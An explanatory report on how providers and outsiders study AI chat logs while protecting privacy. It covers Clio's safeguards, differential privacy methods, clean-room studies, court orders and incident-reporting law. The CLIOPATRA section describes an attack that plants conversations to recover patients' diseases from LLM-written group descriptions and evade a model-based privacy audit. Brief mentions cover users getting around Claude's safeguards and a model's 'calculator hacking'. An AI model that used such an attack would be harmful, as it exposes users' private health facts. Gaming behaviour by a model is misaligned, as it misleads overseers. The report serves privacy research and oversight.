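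Providers have no logs of models that people run on their own computers. If a company tightens its rules and then detects fewer cases of misuse, some of the people responsible may have given up, while others may have moved to a model that nobody monitors. The company can't use its logs to tell the two groups apart. Evidence about misuse as a whole has to come from records of the damage, such as search engines' data on spam or victims' reports of fraud to their banks, and these rarely show which model, if any, was involved.

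## Privacy limits and outside access to the logs

Publishing conversations would let outsiders check a provider's findings, but it would also expose what users have confided about their health, money and employers. Providers therefore publish summaries and rates. Each privacy protection they add removes some detail that outsiders may need to find a problem.

### Clio's four protections

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to keep private anything that could identify a person, a small community such as a village of 100 people, or a small organisation such as a business of 15. It has four protections:

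1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each group has instructions to leave out private information too.
4. A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

Suppose 14 tenants ask Claude about the same small letting agency, which keeps deposits on false grounds. The summaries omit the agency's name, so the conversations would probably be grouped with thousands of others about deposits. Even if they formed their own group, a minimum of 15 conversations per group would exclude it. A researcher would learn that many tenants have disputes over deposits, but not that one firm causes an unusual number of them.

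The privacy protections limit what researchers and readers can learn about users, but they still let Anthropic investigate individual users. Its safety staff keep small groups in their results, skip the final audit, and can trace results to specific accounts, although only a few authorised people may view these results.

To test the protections, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and scored the text at each stage for private information. They found none in the final groups. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of groups, because each has only one description to check. Finding no leaks in 100 groups, for example, would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 3%. The test also used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show what happens when someone tries to make the system leak.

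### Can someone recover private facts?

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee because three of its four protections rely on a language model following instructions. Suppose each of the three misses one private fact in ten. One fact in 1,000 would get past all three if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten would if they all missed the same facts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated.

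In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found such a shared weakness. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the group descriptions.

The first protection often failed without any interference. Summaries by Claude 3 Haiku still revealed the disease in 49% of the medical conversations. When Claude models ran the whole system, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing only from the facts already known. With three other families of models, the attacker succeeded in 42% to 81% of cases.

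A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when it found a match. With Claude models, it made a guess for 17 of 100 patients and was right every time, though with so few guesses its true accuracy could be as low as 84%. Among 100,000 other conversations, it identified the disease of only two patients in 100, even though the attacker knew five symptoms for each.

In tests across the four model families, the automated audit flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had recovered a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. Most readers could not identify a 47-year-old man with lung cancer from such a description, but a colleague who already knows his age and symptoms might.

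These tests don't show how often such an attack would work on Anthropic's own system. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company argues that planting conversations is impractical because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling and staff review every description before release. Random sampling also protects the target. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical 100 million, each has a 1 in 400 chance of being included.

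Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access means more people know a study's design in advance. They also think privacy tests should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. One of the three researchers works at Google, which has developed a competing method, but that is not a reason to dismiss the audit's failures.

Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from published group descriptions. They identified no one, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked only from published material, whereas the attacker in the *CLIOPATRA* tests could influence the data, so the two results don't contradict each other. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will hide more small groups from researchers.

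### Differential privacy and its cost

*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee. A method has this property if any result it might produce is almost equally likely with or without any one conversation in the data. For a method $M$, any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results $E$,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta.$$

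$\varepsilon$ limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for that limit to fail. Ignoring $\delta$, including a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon = 10$. The protection comes from random noise, so it holds even if a language model fails to follow its instructions.

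Differential privacy makes a single count only slightly less accurate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a standard method changes the count by about one on average, so 30 flagged conversations in 100,000 might appear as 29 or 31. Describing unknown topics in words is much harder to do privately, because one unusual conversation could change the description.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's attempt to solve this problem. The system adds noise when it forms groups of conversations and counts their members. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model describes each group using only the group's most common keywords, so it can't repeat a private detail from a conversation.

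The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The total $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the paper's privacy settings.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
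| 5 | About 150 | 8% |

The limits describe the worst case, and actual leakage may be far smaller. The only noisy setting that kept most topics offers a very weak formal guarantee, but Annamalai and colleagues found that weak settings can still help in practice. With Claude models and $\varepsilon = 25$, 48% of their cautious attacker's guesses were right, compared with 100% against Clio.

Urania also loses detail within the topics it keeps. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

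Language models asked to compare the two systems nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the systems separately gave both less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the lost detail more readily than models do. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of image generation that uses Urania, gives the preference too much weight by citing it as evidence that the method extracts meaningful insights.

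A test with definite answers was less favourable to Urania. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, had a model answer questions about WildChat using only each method's published output. It could answer 6–7% of the questions correctly from Urania's output and 53–63% from the output of SHIP, their own differentially private method. SHIP does better partly because analysts give it their questions in advance, and it builds a table of categories to answer them. Urania is meant for exploring data when analysts don't yet know what to ask. The two methods therefore differ in much the same way as fixed categories and Clio's groups, except that both add privacy noise.

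Urania's privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, but people often return to the same subject. If someone discusses an illness in 20 conversations, a method with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each conversation only guarantees $\varepsilon = 20$ for all of them together. At that level, including the conversations could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 485 million. Protecting all of a person's conversations together requires more noise or a cap on how many each person contributes.

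### Aggregates and public conversations

Outsiders can most easily get published aggregates, such as OpenAI's downloadable files and Anthropic's figures, which Anthropic now provides by month. They can use these to test claims about trends, check the arithmetic and look for inconsistencies, such as the disagreement between OpenAI's two series about work use. But they can't test whether a classifier labelled the conversations correctly.

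Anyone can read the conversations in public collections such as WildChat, label them again and test a provider's published prompts on them. These collections are useful for checking whether a labelling method works, or whether a model can misbehave in response to ordinary requests. They are less useful for estimating current rates, and OpenAI's replays of WildChat gave only rough forecasts. Donated conversations, such as those in the Rutgers panel, are better for studying what people do with current products.

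### Studies on a company's own data

A clean-room study lets outsiders ask questions about private data that stay on the company's computers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote its own questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and counts. They could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules.

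This arrangement lets outsiders test claims about user behavior that the company might never have examined. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

The labelling is the weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody may read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all results from one Oxford question because it suspected this problem. It also warns that Claude will report a fault in every conversation if the question asks for one.

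Anthropic also withheld or edited 1.8–3.3% of the groups it reviewed, mainly because they described how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing those methods could help others misuse Claude, but withholding them prevents outsiders from testing how well the safeguards work. The pilot was also limited because it excluded business customers and Anthropic chose research teams it already knew.

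### Court orders and evaluators inside companies

Courts can force a company to hand over the conversations themselves. On 5 January 2026, a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is at most about 0.2% of the total. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was drawn at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and excludes business and API customers.

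ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs. The court refused, finding that the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order adequately protected users. The full sample is much better evidence. If 20 of the 20 million conversations contained a copied article, the plaintiffs could estimate a rate of one in a million. With only OpenAI's search results, they would have to trust that its search method had found every case.

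In March 2026, a magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs could show how often ChatGPT copied such text without the filter. Court-ordered disclosure can therefore help test claims about a model's past behaviour, but only claims relevant to the case. The 20 million logs can't show how today's models behave, and the protective order limits what the plaintiffs may do with them.

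Evaluators inside a company could test claims that other outsiders can't. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept such evaluators. With access to raw logs and hidden reasoning, they could check whether a grader's labels are right, whether a published rate matches the records, and whether the company left out an important finding. METR had this kind of access after the Hugging Face attack but had too little time to check many of its labels. The value of the new arrangements will depend on whether evaluators can choose which records to read, stay long enough to check them, and publish without the company's approval.

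### What the law requires

Current rules on frontier AI require companies to report some incidents, mostly to governments. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to monitor their most powerful models after release and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to give independent evaluators access to these models, including their chains of thought where available.

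California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act exempts those reports from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

None of these three gives researchers a right to see usage logs. The deadlines also start only once a company knows about an incident, so in a case like the Medicare breach, they wouldn't cover the weeks before OpenAI noticed it.

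### The dispute over company-controlled evidence

Providers have good reasons to withhold some data. Conversations contain secrets, and removing names doesn't reliably make them anonymous. Tamkin and colleagues add that usage data can reveal a company's customer base to competitors. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the newspaper's demand for 20 million conversations as an invasion of users' privacy.

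Critics question whether privacy is the real concern. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. Keeping less data would protect users but make harm harder to study. The disempowerment researchers, for example, needed a year of conversations.

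The stronger criticism is that even accurate reports can mislead if the company chooses what to include. Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Anka Reuel on company reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Suppose a provider tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and ten rates rise and ten fall by chance. It could truthfully announce ten improvements without mentioning the rest. Choosing which dates to report has a similar effect. OpenAI's February 2026 update left out new rates of users in distress, so readers can't tell whether those rates had risen or fallen.

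Companies have published unflattering results, including OpenAI's failure to predict calculator hacking and Anthropic's finding that users often liked potentially disempowering conversations. These are reasons to take their research seriously, but they don't show what else the companies measured. To make that clear, a provider could announce its measures and publication dates in advance, then report every result and its graders' error rates, without releasing any conversations. Trade secrets might justify withholding a few of these figures, but users' privacy is a poor reason to withhold most of them.
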